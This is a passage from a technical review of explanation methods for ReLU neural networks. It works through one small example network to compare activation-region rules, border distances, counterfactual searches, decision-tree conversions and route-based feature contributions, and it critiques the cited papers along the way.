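*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) offers this reduced list to explain why a network made a decision. The paper's first algorithm runs the input through the network, records the pattern, writes down the region's inequalities, adds one for each rival class, and removes the redundant ones with linear programs. The paper writes the class conditions using softmax probabilities, which are not linear in the features. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, though, so comparing scores gives the same region.

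Woods and colleagues say the computation takes O(n) linear programs for n neurons. Each program also gets slower as neurons and features are added, but neither the number of programs nor the slowdown matters much for a classifier with a few dozen neurons. Readability is a bigger problem. A network with 30 features can produce inequalities that each involve all 30, and they concede that such explanations are "arguably not very satisfying". They suggest training networks with sparse weights, so that each inequality involves fewer features.

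They also suggest listing the region's corners instead of its inequalities because, they say, corners give a lower and upper limit for each feature. But the class A part of the example region is unbounded, so its corners alone do not describe it. If we cap x1 at 3, the corners are (1.25, −0.25), (1.25, 1.08), (3, −2) and (3, 1.67), which give ranges of 1.25 to 3 for x1 and −2 to 1.67 for x2. The input (1.3, 1.6) is within both ranges, but its margin is −6.4 and its class is B. Separate ranges describe a region correctly only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes, and regions of ReLU networks rarely are. The number of corners can also double with every added feature.

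### The distance to the nearest border

We can use the inequalities to check whether a new input is still in the region. Often it is more useful to have a single number for how far the input can move in any direction before some neuron switches.

Inside the region, a neuron's pre-activation z is a linear function of the features. A step of length r changes it by at most r times the length of its gradient with respect to the input, and it changes by exactly that much if the step runs along the gradient. To bring z to zero, the shortest step therefore has length

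distance = |z| / (length of the gradient of z with respect to the input).

The gradient is the neuron's row of C, which the loop has already computed. For g2 it is (−1, 3), with length √10 ≈ 3.16. The pre-activation is −1, so the distance is 1/√10 ≈ 0.316.

| Neuron | Pre-activation at (2, 1) | Gradient | Distance | Distance using own weight row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | (1, −1) | 0.707 | 0.707 |
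| h2 | 2 | (1, 1) | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| h3 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| g1 | 2 | (2, 0) | 1.000 | 0.816 |
| g2 | −1 | (−1, 3) | **0.316** | **0.408** |

The nearest border belongs to g2, and the shortest step to it ends at (1.9, 1.3). This distance, the smallest in the list, is exact because no other neuron switches before that point. Larger distances for second-layer neurons are less reliable because they are calculated as if the neuron's border were straight, but it can bend once an earlier neuron has switched.

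Rescaling a neuron doesn't change this distance, but changing the units of the features does. If one feature is an income in euros and another an age in years, a distance of 5 has no sensible meaning until the features are on a common scale.

### Region sizes reported for Iris

The last column of the table follows the formula that Barua and colleagues print for Re3, which uses the neuron's own weight row. In the first layer, that row is the gradient with respect to the input, so the formula agrees with the one that uses the gradient. The weight row of g2 is (−2, 1, 1), with length √6, and it applies to the outputs of h1, h2 and h3. The quotient of 0.408 therefore measures how far those outputs would have to move to reach g2's border, not how far x1 and x2 would. It is too large to be a safety radius for the input, because a step of 0.35 from (2, 1) straight towards g2's border ends near (1.889,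 1.332), where g2 is already on.

This affects how to read their results on region size. For the Iris flowers, with standardised features, they report a median distance to the nearest border of 0.145 with two hidden layers and 0.109 with three. They also plot a "validity curve", which shows the share of test flowers that can move a given distance and stay in their region. At a distance of 0.5, the share is 23.3% (7 of 30 flowers) with two hidden layers and 6.7% (2 of 30) with three. They calculate the curve from the border distances without moving any inputs, so an error in the distances carries over to the curve.

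If the code used by Barua and colleagues follows their printed formula, their figures mix distances in the features with distances in hidden-layer outputs. The true medians could be smaller or larger, depending on whether the earlier layers stretch or shrink a step. Repeating the measurement with gradients would settle this with very little work. They also conclude that deeper networks have smaller regions, which may well be true. But their three-layer network has 28 hidden neurons, while the two-layer one has 12, and more neurons tend to mean a closer border at any depth.

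### A radius within which the class cannot change

The class can change if the margin reaches zero inside the region or if the input moves into another region, where a different rule applies. Singla and Feizi compute the distance from the input to the line where the local margin is zero and the distance to the nearest neuron's border. They prove that no input closer than the smaller of these two distances can have another class.

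At (2, 1), the margin is 3 and its gradient is (4, 0), so the first distance is 3/4 = 0.75. The second distance, 0.316, is smaller, so it is the guaranteed radius. The calculation needs only one forward pass. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, Singla and Feizi report 0.0037 seconds, compared with 0.7 to 1.3 seconds for three earlier methods. They took the earlier methods' times from the earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods on their own machine.

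The guarantee is conservative because the input keeps its class for some distance beyond g2's border. Crossing the border changes the rule, but the margin there is still 2.6.

### A feature with weight zero can still flip the class

At (2, 1), the local rule gives x2 a weight of zero. Lowering x1 is one way to get class B. The margin 4·x1 − 5 reaches zero at x1 = 1.25, and the point (1.25, 1) is still in the region, so x1 has to fall by 0.75. Despite its zero weight, x2 may still have played a part in the decision, and changing it may also lead to class B.

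But raising x2 works too, and it takes a smaller change. With x1 held at 2, this is what happens:

| x2 | What happens | Margin rule from here on | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 4·x1 − 5 | 3 |
| 1.333 | g2 switches on | 7·x1 − 9·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| 1.5 | h3 switches on | 14·x1 − 23·x2 + 8 | 1.5 |
| 1.565 | class changes to B | 14·x1 − 23·x2 + 8 | 0 |

The rule gives x2 a weight of zero, and the margin stays constant as x2 rises by a third of a unit to 1.333. Then g2 turns on and the weight becomes −9. Once h3 is on as well, the weight is −23. A rise of 0.565 in x2 is enough to flip the decision.

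The shortest change that alters the decision moves both features. The line 14·x1 − 23·x2 + 8 = 0 is 13/√725 ≈ 0.483 from (2, 1), and the nearest point on it is about (1.749, 1.412). At that point h3 and g2 are both on, so the nearest boundary with class B is outside the region where the trace was exact and can't be found from the local rule.

Formal explanation leads to the same conclusion about x2 without examining neurons. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the class whatever values the other features take. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the established term "abductive explanation" for a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. A "contrastive explanation" is a smallest set of features that makes another class possible when they are free to vary. At (2, 1), freeing either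 feature on its own can produce class B, so the contrastive explanations are {x1} and {x2}, and the only abductive explanation is {x1, x2}. Fixing x1 = 2 does not guarantee class A, even though the local rule uses only x1.

### "Why not" explanations

The question of why an input did not get class B needs a rule for choosing which class B input to compare it with. Woods and colleagues choose the one whose activation pattern differs in the fewest neurons. Their second algorithm works as follows:

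1. Record the pattern and the region of the input.
2. Use a linear program to check whether any input in that region gets the other class. If so, stop and report the inequality that separates the two classes there.
3. Otherwise, try every pattern that differs in one neuron, then every pattern that differs in two, and so on. For each pattern, check whether its region exists and contains the other class.
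4. At the first success, report the inequalities of the neurons that differ.

In this search, changing a neuron's state means moving the input to a point where the neuron has that state, rather than forcing the neuron off while the input stays fixed.

At (2, 1), the algorithm stops at step 2, because the region contains class B inputs such as (1.1, 1). Its answer is that the network chose A over B because 4·x1 − 5 > 0. That is true, and it steers the reader to x1 and a change of 0.75. Searching further would have found closer class B inputs:

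| Neurons that differ from (2, 1) | Nearest point on the boundary with B | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1.25, 1) | 0.750 |
| g2 | (1.4, 1.2) | 0.632 |
| g2 and h3 | (1.749, 1.412) | 0.483 |

In this example, the nearest point where the decision changes gets closer as more neurons switch. The number of switched neurons measures how many borders are crossed, but not how far apart they are, so a point across two nearby borders can be closer to the input than a point within the input's own region.

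The input (0, 0) gets class B, and all five neurons are off. Its region contains only class B, so the search moves to other patterns. None of the five patterns that differ in one neuron leads to class A, because three have a constant margin of −1 and two do not occur. Among the ten patterns that differ in two neurons, only (1,0,0 | 1,0) contains class A inputs. The reported explanation is that h1 and g1 would have to be on, which means x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 1.

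This answer is incomplete. At (0.6, −0.6), both conditions hold and h1 and g1 are on, but the margin is −0.6, so the class is still B. Class A in that region also requires x1 − x2 > 1.5. The constraints that Woods and colleagues describe as the minimum set distinguishing the two outputs only separate two regions, and the new region may contain both classes. Adding the margin condition to the constraints would fix this.

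In the worst case, the search has to go through all 2^n patterns. Woods and colleagues expect it to stop early in practice, since a single suitable region is enough. A network with 28 hidden neurons has 28 patterns at distance one, 378 at distance two and 3,276 at distance three, so stopping early saves a lot of computation. The redundancy test also reduces the number of patterns to check at distance one. At (2, 1), the inequalities for h1 and h3 were redundant, and switching either neuron alone gives a pattern that never occurs. Only h2, g1 and g2 have a neighbouring region across their border.

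The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't report how often the search stops early, how long the explanations get on a trained network, or whether anyone finds them useful. It discusses explanations, in its own words, "from a purely theoretical basis" and calls for feedback from users and regulators.

### PICE and the nearest input of another class

A person refused a loan would rather know the smallest change to the application that would reverse the decision than the smallest change to the pattern of active neurons. *PICE* (Villani, Albini and colleagues, 2024) computes this change to the application exactly, using straight-line distance in the feature space.

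Their method first finds every region of the network. It builds the patterns one neuron at a time and drops a branch as soon as the states chosen so far cannot occur together. In the example network, the first-layer states (1,0,1) cannot occur together, so the method would skip the four full patterns that begin with them. It then cuts each region along the line where the margin is zero, so each piece has one class. Finally, it finds the nearest piece with the other class and the nearest point in that piece. Villani and colleagues prove that this always gives the closest point if the network predicts more than one class. For (2, 1), it would return the point at distance 0.483.

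Experiments with PICE suggest that finding every region is feasible for the smallest networks, although Woods and colleagues consider it generally infeasible even for small ones. On four datasets about income and credit, Villani and colleagues used networks with three layers of seven neurons each, which have about two million conceivable patterns. The full method took an average of 64 seconds per explanation on the Adult income data and 42 seconds on the Lending Club loan data.

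They also tried two shortcuts:

| | Adult: seconds | Adult: distance | Lending Club: seconds | Lending Club: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 63.5 | 0.064 | 41.8 | 0.015 |
| Regions that contain data points | 0.50 | 0.064 | 0.48 | 0.015 |
| Regions hit by random samples near the input | 0.71 | 0.507 | 0.67 | 4.528 |

Searching only regions that contain data gave the same average distances as the full search in about a hundredth of the time. It isn't guaranteed to find the nearest point, but it would be a sensible first choice for a small classifier, especially since tracing the training data already produces the list of regions. Random sampling, the variant that Villani and colleagues designed for speed, was slower and much less accurate. On the loan data, its average distance was about 300 times that of the full search.

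The nearest point can be impractical as advice because it may change many features. On the loan data, it changed 64 on average, most of them presumably by tiny amounts. A variant that looks for changes in few features reduced the average to three, but the average distance rose from 0.015 to 2.1, and it found no solution for 13% of applicants. The same trade-off exists at (2, 1), where changing only x2 requires a distance of 0.565 and changing both features requires 0.483.

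The nearest point also sits exactly on the boundary. When Villani and colleagues moved their solutions for the Adult data slightly at random, only half kept the new class. Continuing a little past the boundary in the same direction raised this to 99%. Ignatiev and colleagues instead look for changes that guarantee a different class over a whole set of inputs. Suppose that both features of the example network range from 0 to 3. Letting x2 vary then makes class B possible, but setting x2 to 3 guarantees it, because the margin is −19 for every x1.

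### Sufficient conditions that span several regions

The conditions for class A at (2, 1) hold only up to the border of g2, although the network still predicts A beyond it. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) look for sufficient conditions that can extend past the first border. They give a logical solver two contradictory statements: that the input equals the given example, and that the network predicts some other class. Craig interpolation then uses the solver's proof of the contradiction to derive the explanation, a looser condition on the input that still rules out every other class.

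ReLUs are hard for the solver because each neuron adds two cases to check. Kolárik and colleagues therefore fix some neurons in the state they have at the example, leaving one case for each. They add each fixed neuron's inequality to the explanation so that the explanation remains valid for the real network.

The example network shows why this addition is necessary. If all five neurons are fixed in their states at (2, 1), the network reduces to its linear rule, and x1 > 1.25 is enough for class A. That condition isn't enough in the real network, where (2, 1.6) satisfies it but gets class B. Restoring the five neurons' inequalities makes the explanation correct and identical to the "why" explanation above.

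To decide which neurons to leave free, Kolárik and colleagues search for a similar input with a different class and compare the two patterns. They call the neurons that switch between the two inputs relevant and fix all the others. For (2, 1) and the class B input (2, 1.6), the relevant neurons are g2 and h3. If we leave these two free and keep h1, h2 and g1 on, a hand calculation gives these conditions for class A:

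```
x1 > 1.25
x1 + x2 > 1
9·x2 < 7·x1 + 1
23·x2 < 14·x1 + 8
```

These conditions cover the class A parts of all three regions that the path from x2 = 1 to x2 = 1.6 passes through, including the point (2, 1.4), which the first set missed. They also give an upper limit on x2, which the local rule lacked. At x1 = 2, the last line gives x2 < 1.565. The conditions are still not necessary for class A, because (1, −1) gets that class without meeting them.

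Which neurons count as relevant depends on the second input. If the second input is (1.1, 1), which gets class B inside the original region, no neuron switches and the relevant set is empty. Kolárik and colleagues use a gradient-based search for the second input, which tends to find a nearby one but does not guarantee the nearest. A neuron outside the relevant set may therefore matter for a different second input in class B.

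Kolárik and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets and two medical ones, with 50 neurons per hidden layer and 100 inputs per dataset. When they neither fixed any neurons nor steered the solver towards the neurons' states at the example, the method never finished on heart-attack networks with more than four hidden layers. Fixing neurons made much deeper networks tractable. Contrary to the hand calculation above, fixing every neuron usually gave the broadest explanations on heart-attack networks with one to four layers, and 98% of the explanations found with the relevant neurons left free lay inside the corresponding explanation found with every neuron fixed. They attribute this to interpolation, which can loosen conditions more easily when the remaining problem is simple. The solver returns a sufficient condition but not necessarily the widest one, so leaving neurons free to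 change state doesn't guarantee a broader explanation.

The explanations can also take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for those from VeriX, an earlier tool that gives each feature its own range. A person can read the four inequalities for a network with five neurons directly, but for the networks in these tests, another program has to process the explanation first, for example by finding how far each pixel of a digit can darken before the guarantee no longer holds.

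## Reading the pattern as a path through a decision tree

The inequalities that bound a region also work as a sequence of yes-or-no tests, like those in a decision tree. An input starts at the tree's root, and each answer sends it down one of two branches until it reaches a leaf, which holds the result. In an ordinary decision tree, each test compares a single feature with a threshold, such as whether an applicant's income is above 30,000. Trees that test weighted sums of several features are called oblique or multivariate trees, and every ReLU network can be written exactly as one.

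### The path of (2, 1)

The construction gives each hidden neuron one level of the tree, so the example network's tree has h1 at the root, followed by h2, h3, g1 and g2. Each node tests whether its neuron is on, using a formula for the pre-activation in terms of x1 and x2 that depends on the answers at earlier nodes. Each leaf stores the linear rule for its pattern.

| Level | Test | Value at (2, 1) | Answer |
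|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 − x2 > 0 | 1 | yes |
| h2 | x1 + x2 − 1 > 0 | 2 | yes |
| h3 | −x1 + 2·x2 − 1 > 0 | −1 | no |
| g1 | 2·x1 − 2 > 0 | 2 | yes |
| g2 | −x1 + 3·x2 − 2 > 0 | −1 | no |
| Leaf | margin = 4·x1 − 5 | 3 | class A |

The last two tests apply only after the answers yes, yes, no. If h3 had been on, its output of −x1 + 2·x2 − 1 would have entered g2 with a weight of 1, and the test for g2 would have been

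(−x1 + 3·x2 − 2) + (−x1 + 2·x2 − 1) = −2·x1 + 5·x2 − 3 > 0.

The input (2, 1.6) takes that branch. Its value in the new test is 1, so g2 is on and the input reaches the leaf 14·x1 − 23·x2 + 8, where the margin is −0.8 and the class is B.

The tests within a layer can be done in any order. Here, h1, h2 and h3 receive only the features, so none of their tests depends on another's result. Testing h3 first would give no, yes, yes and lead to the same leaf. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses this fact in a proof, which splits a layer of several neurons into layers of one neuron each, with no connections among them, and then reads off one tree level per layer. The original layers must still be tested in order, because the test for g2 depends on which of h1, h2 and h3 are on.

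### From 32 leaves to 12

The full tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 tests and 32 leaves, but only 12 patterns occur, so no input ever reaches the other 20 leaves. After "yes" for h1 and "no" for h2, for example, the answer for h3 can only be "no". A test with only one possible answer can be dropped, which leaves 11 tests:

```
if x1 − x2 > 0:                          (h1)
    if x1 + x2 − 1 > 0:                  (h2)
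        if −x1 + 2·x2 − 1 > 0:           (h3)
            margin = 14·x1 − 23·x2 + 8
        else if 2·x1 − 2 > 0:            (g1)
            if −x1 + 3·x2 − 2 > 0:       (g2)
                margin = 7·x1 − 9·x2 + 1
            else:
                margin = 4·x1 − 5        <- (2, 1)
        else:
            margin = −1
    else if x1 − x2 − 1 > 0:             (g1)
        margin = 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 3
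    else:
        margin = −1
else if x1 + x2 − 1 > 0:                 (h2)
    if −x1 + 2·x2 − 1 > 0:               (h3)
        if 3·x2 − 3 > 0:                 (g2)
            margin = −9·x2 + 8
        else:
            margin = −1
    else:
        margin = −1
else if −x1 + 2·x2 − 1 > 0:              (h3)
    if −x1 + 2·x2 − 2 > 0:               (g2)
        margin = 3·x1 − 6·x2 + 5
    else:
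        margin = −1
else:
    margin = −1
```

Reordering the tests within a layer changes the length of some paths but not the size of this tree. The 12 patterns stay the same, so the tree still has 12 leaves. It also still has 11 tests, because a tree whose tests all have two possible answers has one more leaf than it has tests.

*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that builds the reduced tree directly. Before adding a test, the algorithm uses linear programs to check whether both answers are still possible given the answers above it. If only one is, the neuron gets no node on that branch. Once no neuron is left to test, the algorithm checks whether the region contains more than one class, and if so adds a test that compares two scores. In the example network, four of the 12 leaves contain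 both classes, so the tree needs four more tests, such as 4·x1 − 5 > 0. It then has 15 tests and 16 leaves, and each leaf contains a single class.

Every leaf below "no" for h1 belongs to class B, so the example network assigns class A only when x1 is greater than x2. The tree makes this rule visible, while it is hard to see in the weights. A tree that only has to return the class can stop at that "no", which saves five tests, but it would no longer record the states of the other four neurons for those inputs.

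### How the construction developed

Lee and Jaakkola reached the equivalence by starting from oblique trees, which are hard to train. They wanted to train them by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks. Their "locally constant networks" look up a fixed output for each activation pattern, so the leaves hold constants instead of linear rules. They proved that these networks and oblique decision trees can represent exactly the same functions, though their sizes can be very different. A network with M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M leaves, while their general recipe for turning a tree of depth T into a network uses 2^T − 1 neurons, one for each test.

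The network can be so much smaller because its tests share weights. The full tree of the example network has 31 tests, each with two weights and a constant, and all 93 of these numbers come from the 17 weights and biases of the hidden layers. Someone designing an oblique tree from scratch could choose each test independently, but here the eight possible versions of the g1 test are all combinations of the same few numbers.

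Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, started from trained ReLU classifiers. Their algorithm, EC-DT, grows the whole tree layer by layer, turns each leaf into a rule made of inequalities, and deletes the rules whose inequalities contradict each other. (Anyone who implements it should note that the printed pseudocode has the two inequalities the wrong way round, listing "> 0" for a neuron that is off.)

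Aytekin (2022) made the broader claim that any neural network, including convolutional and recurrent networks, can be represented as a decision tree. In *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2023) formally proved that feedforward ReLU networks can be represented exactly as decision trees, but they acknowledge that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge.

In the same year, Orfanos and Lelis used the construction to write control programs (*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, 2023). Actor-critic training uses one network to choose actions and another to judge them. Orfanos and Lelis translate only the first into nested if-then-else statements like those above. They keep that network small because smaller networks give shorter programs, but let the other be large.

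### RENTT

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation). RENTT uses the same masked products as the tracing loop but puts the biases in the weight matrices. Each input gets an extra entry that is always 1, and each bias becomes the weight on that entry. An activation matrix then holds the slope of each neuron's active piece on its diagonal and any offset in its leftmost column. For a ReLU the offsets are zero, so the matrix is the tracing loop's mask with an additional 1 for the constant entry.

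Monke and colleagues define the effective weights layer by layer. D_0 is the first weight matrix, and each later D_i is W_i·A_i·D_(i−1), where A_i is the activation matrix. On the path of (2, 1), the matrices are as follows, with columns for the constant, x1 and x2:

```
D_0 =   1   0   0     constant
        0   1  −1     test for h1
       −1   1   1     test for h2
       −1  −1   2     test for h3

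D_1 =   1   0   0     constant
       −2   2   0     test for g1
       −2  −1   3     test for g2

D_2 =  −2   2   0     score of A
        3  −2   0     score of B
```

The rows of D_0 and D_1 are the five tests, and the rows of D_2 are the two scores at the leaf.

To keep the tree small, RENTT builds only the branches that samples in a given dataset follow. It runs all the samples through the first layer and creates a node for each pattern that occurs. It then does the same for each following layer, extending only the partial patterns that at least one sample produces. Each node stores its pattern, its effective weights and the samples that pass through it.

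Suppose the dataset consists of (2, 1), (3, 1), (0, 0) and (2, 1.6). These inputs have three different patterns, so the tree gets three leaves instead of 12. It matches the network exactly on these four inputs. But the input (2, 1.4) produces the answers yes, yes, no, yes, yes, and the tree has no branch to follow after the fifth answer. Monke and colleagues describe this limitation and suggest adding missing branches as needed, which means keeping the original network. Alternatively, RENTT could remove only the branches that no input can reach, as Chang and colleagues do, but this takes much more time and memory. For a network small enough to trace by hand, the exact check seems worth the extra computation, because unfamiliar inputs are often the ones that need explaining.

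Monke and colleagues timed RENTT against EC-DT on the Iris dataset, a diabetes dataset and a car evaluation dataset. They trained ten networks for each number of hidden neurons and ran everything on a workstation with 96 GB of memory.

| | RENTT | EC-DT |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of run time with n hidden neurons | n^1.3 to n^1.5 | n^18.9 to n^19.0 |
| Growth of memory | n^1.7 to n^1.9 | n^8.6 to n^8.7 |
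| Projected time for 10,000 neurons | 160 to 1,900 seconds | over 10^57 seconds |
| Projected memory for 10,000 neurons | 31 to 630 GB | over 10^23 GB |

The figures for 10,000 neurons are extrapolated from lines fitted to much smaller networks. For EC-DT they are probably far too low, because the fit uses growth as a power of n, while the number of leaves in a full tree doubles with every neuron. With 10,000 neurons, the number of leaves has more than 3,000 digits.

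The comparison is also between two different tasks, since EC-DT is meant to cover the whole input space and RENTT covers only a list of samples. Each sample has one path, so a RENTT tree for the 150 Iris flowers can't have more than 150 leaves, however many neurons the network has. This limit explains most of RENTT's speed. The size of a RENTT tree therefore reflects the size of the dataset as well as the complexity of the network. For their later experiments, Monke and colleagues mostly used hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons, for which a full tree would have 4,096 leaves. Their largest network had layers of 64 and 32, or about 8·10^28 possible leaves, so they had to build its tree from the samples.

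The theory covers more than plain ReLU layers, although the published code handles only fully connected networks. An activation function with three straight pieces gives each node three branches. Max pooling over four values adds at most six tests, one for each pair of values. A recurrent network needs one level per neuron at each time step. Sigmoid and tanh must be approximated by straight pieces, and each added piece makes the tree larger.

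The tracing loop already gives the tests on an input's path and the rule at the end, so tracing one decision doesn't require building the tree. Building it makes sense only for comparing that path with other inputs' paths.

### Is the network a decision tree?

The claim is correct as a statement about functions, because the tree and the network return the same scores for every input, provided that the tree keeps all reachable branches. The tree is also closer to the network than a tree trained to imitate its predictions would be, since each test corresponds to the state of an actual neuron. Villani and McBurney call such models "white-box" and write that computing the tree "allows us to fully comprehend the global behaviour of the network", but Monke and colleagues, who built the trees, call them "too complex to understand".

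People find ordinary trees readable because each test concerns one feature, the paths are short and there are few leaves. The exact conversion guarantees none of these properties. For the 16-8-4 spam classifier used to test Re3, a full path through the tree has 28 tests, each with 57 weights and a constant, so explaining one e-mail takes 1,624 numbers plus the rule at the leaf. The complete tree would have about 268 million leaves. Removing unreachable branches helps, but Chang and colleagues prove only that the tree's size then grows no faster than a power of the layer width. The exponent rises with the number of features and layers, so this limit is useful for two features but not for 57.

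Nguyen and colleagues measured the difference on networks with two hidden layers of five neurons each. They compared EC-DT with C5, a standard algorithm for ordinary trees, which they trained to reproduce the networks' predictions. Averages for four of their datasets are:

| Dataset | C5: rules | C5: conditions per rule | C5: agreement with network | EC-DT: rules | EC-DT: conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
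| P2 (artificial, circular boundary) | 38.7 | 1.9 | 97.5% | 13.4 | 11.0 |
| Banknote | 12.1 | 2.3 | 98.9% | 45.7 | 11.0 |
| Occupancy | 2.5 | 1.2 | 99.95% | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| Balance | 19.0 | 2.9 | 84.6% | 20.4 | 10.0 |

EC-DT agreed with the network on every test input. Its average number of rules ranged from 10 to 282 across the datasets, compared with 1,024 conceivable patterns. These figures don't count every reachable region, because Nguyen and colleagues also applied C5's pruning procedure. Each EC-DT condition can involve every feature, while a C5 condition involves one.

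On the occupancy data, two or three short rules reproduced nearly all of the network's predictions, so the exact tree adds little for someone who only wants to predict the network's output. On the balance data, the ordinary tree got 15% of the predictions wrong. On P2, the exact tree needed fewer rules, because the ordinary tree tests single features and needs many small steps to follow a slanted or curved boundary. The exact tree is therefore not always larger, but its rules are always longer. A C5 tree, however accurate, doesn't show which neurons were active.

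Nguyen and colleagues offer a compromise called Extended C-Net, which trains a C5 tree on the outputs of the last hidden layer and rewrites the tree's conditions in terms of the original features. On the banknote data, it used about four rules, averaging 6.5 conditions each, and its predictions matched the network's on 99.8% of the test inputs.

So far, exact trees have most clearly helped software rather than human readers. Chang and colleagues converted neural networks into trees for two simulated control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. Each conversion took less than a minute. With the tree, proving that the controller meets its goal was up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for the pole. A program that checks cases one by one benefits from an explicit list of them, even when the list is far too long for a person to read.

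### Summarising the tree by feature importance

Monke and colleagues accept that people can't read these trees directly and propose summarising them as feature importance. Their method, RENTT-FI, takes the effective weights at a leaf as "feature effects" and multiplies them by the feature values to get "feature contributions". For a region, it averages the absolute contributions over the samples in the leaf and reports the sign separately. They argue that the summary loses no information for single decisions and regions, and they use the results as ground truth to judge other importance methods.

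For a single decision, these contributions are the gradient times the input, which the trace already contains, so computing them doesn't require a tree. They describe the leaf completely but leave out the tests that led the input there, and those tests are what the tree adds to the linear rule. For example, x2 appears in four of the five tests on the path of (2, 1), yet its importance is zero.

The global version also gives every region the same weight, regardless of how many samples it contains. Suppose 99 of 100 inputs lie close to (2, 1), where x1 contributes about 8 to the margin, and one lies at (0, 0), where x1 contributes nothing. The global contribution of x1 is then about 4, although the average over the inputs is about 7.9. In a tree with many leaves that hold only one or two samples, unusual inputs can dominate the result.

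Villani and McBurney use the local rules to compute Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of changing it from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over all orders of changing the features. Within one region, this equals the feature's weight times the difference between its actual and baseline values. With (3, 0.5) as the baseline, the Shapley values are 4·(2 − 3) = −4 for x1 and 0 for x2, which add up to the fall in the margin from 7 to 3. The formula requires every mixture of baseline and actual values to stay in the region. With (0, 0) as the baseline, some mixtures fall outside it, and the formula assigns 8 to x1 although the margin rises by only 4.

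It is an open question whether any of these summaries helps people. Monke and colleagues did not test RENTT-FI on users, but they suggest a study of whether its exactness has practical benefits, such as helping people spot incorrect decisions.

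## Splitting the decision into routes through active neurons

Each feature has one weight in the local linear rule, and that weight is already a total. A feature reaches the margin along several routes, and the weight of a route is the product of the connection weights along it. Inactive neurons close their routes, so a feature's weight is the sum over the open ones. For two hidden layers:

```
weight of feature i
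  = sum over all j, k of  s_j · s_k · w(i→j) · w(j→k) · w(k→margin)
```

Here s_j and s_k are the states, 1 or 0, of neuron j in the first layer and neuron k in the second. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) gives the same sum for any number of layers, with further sums for routes that start at a bias. The tracing loop computes this total without listing its terms, because multiplying two matrices adds up the products over all neurons in between.

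At (2, 1), the active neurons are h1, h2 and g1, and g1 has a weight of 2 in the margin. Four routes are open:

| Route | Weight | Feature value | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → g1 | 1·1·2 = 2 | 2 | 4 |
| x1 → h2 → g1 | 1·1·2 = 2 | 2 | 4 |
| x2 → h1 → g1 | −1·1·2 = −2 | 1 | −2 |
| x2 → h2 → g1 | 1·1·2 = 2 | 1 | 2 |

The contributions add up to 8, and the biases bring the total to the margin of 3. (Counting routes to the margin instead of to each class halves the earlier figures, from 24 routes to 12 and from 8 open routes to 4.)

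### What a weight of zero can hide

The weight of x2 is zero because its two routes cancel. A feature with no connections to the network would also have zero weight, whichever neurons were active. But x2 gains an effect when h2 turns off, which happens if x1 stays at 2 and x2 falls below −1. This closes the +2 route and leaves the −2 route open, so lowering x2 further raises the margin, which reaches 5 at (2, −2).

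The closed routes explain what happens in the other direction. These are the weights of all 12 routes when they are open:

| Neurons on the route | From x1 | From x2 | At (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, g1 | 2 | −2 | open |
| h2, g1 | 2 | 2 | open |
| h1, g2 | 6 | −6 | closed by g2 |
| h2, g2 | −3 | −3 | closed by g2 |
| h3, g1 | 4 | −8 | closed by h3 |
| h3, g2 | 3 | −6 | closed by h3 and g2 |

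As x2 rises from 1, its weight goes from 0 to −9 and then to −23. Switching g2 on activates the routes worth −6 and −3, and switching h3 on adds the routes worth −8 and −6. The route weights never change, so one table of them covers all 12 activation regions.

Rescaling a neuron leaves both its contribution and the route weights unchanged. But networks that compute the same function can have different amounts of cancellation between routes. Suppose we replace h2 with two copies, one with its outgoing weights multiplied by 3 and the other by −2. The scores stay the same for every input, but the x1 route worth 2 becomes two routes worth 6 and −4. Large opposing routes may therefore reflect redundant weights rather than conflicting evidence.

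### How fast the routes multiply

The number of routes to one output is the number of features times the width of every hidden layer. Adding a layer of 10 neurons multiplies the number of routes by 10, and doubling the width of all three hidden layers in a network multiplies it by 8. The 16-8-4 spam classifier used to test Re3 has only 28 hidden neurons but 57·16·8·4 = 29,184 routes. If half of each layer is active, 3,648 of them are open, whereas the linear rule needs only 57 weights and a bias. A digit classifier with 784 pixels and three hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 1.6 billion routes. For all but the smallest networks, any route explanation has to leave out most routes, and the methods differ mainly in how they select the ones to include.

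### Critical paths found by pruning

An early approach keeps only the smallest part of the network that still gives the same answer. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes the "critical data routing paths" that Wang and others proposed for image classifiers in 2018. Their method attaches a gate to each channel, which is the output of one convolutional filter. For a single input, it adjusts the gates to push as many as possible to zero while preserving the prediction. The channels whose gates stay positive form the critical path. On VGG-16, a large image classifier, this removed about 87% of the network without changing the prediction.

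However, a pruned network can make the same prediction through a different computation, one that relies on neurons that were off before pruning. In the example network at (2, 1), h1 lowers the pre-activation of g2 by 2. Removing h1 raises that pre-activation from −1 to 1, which turns g2 on.

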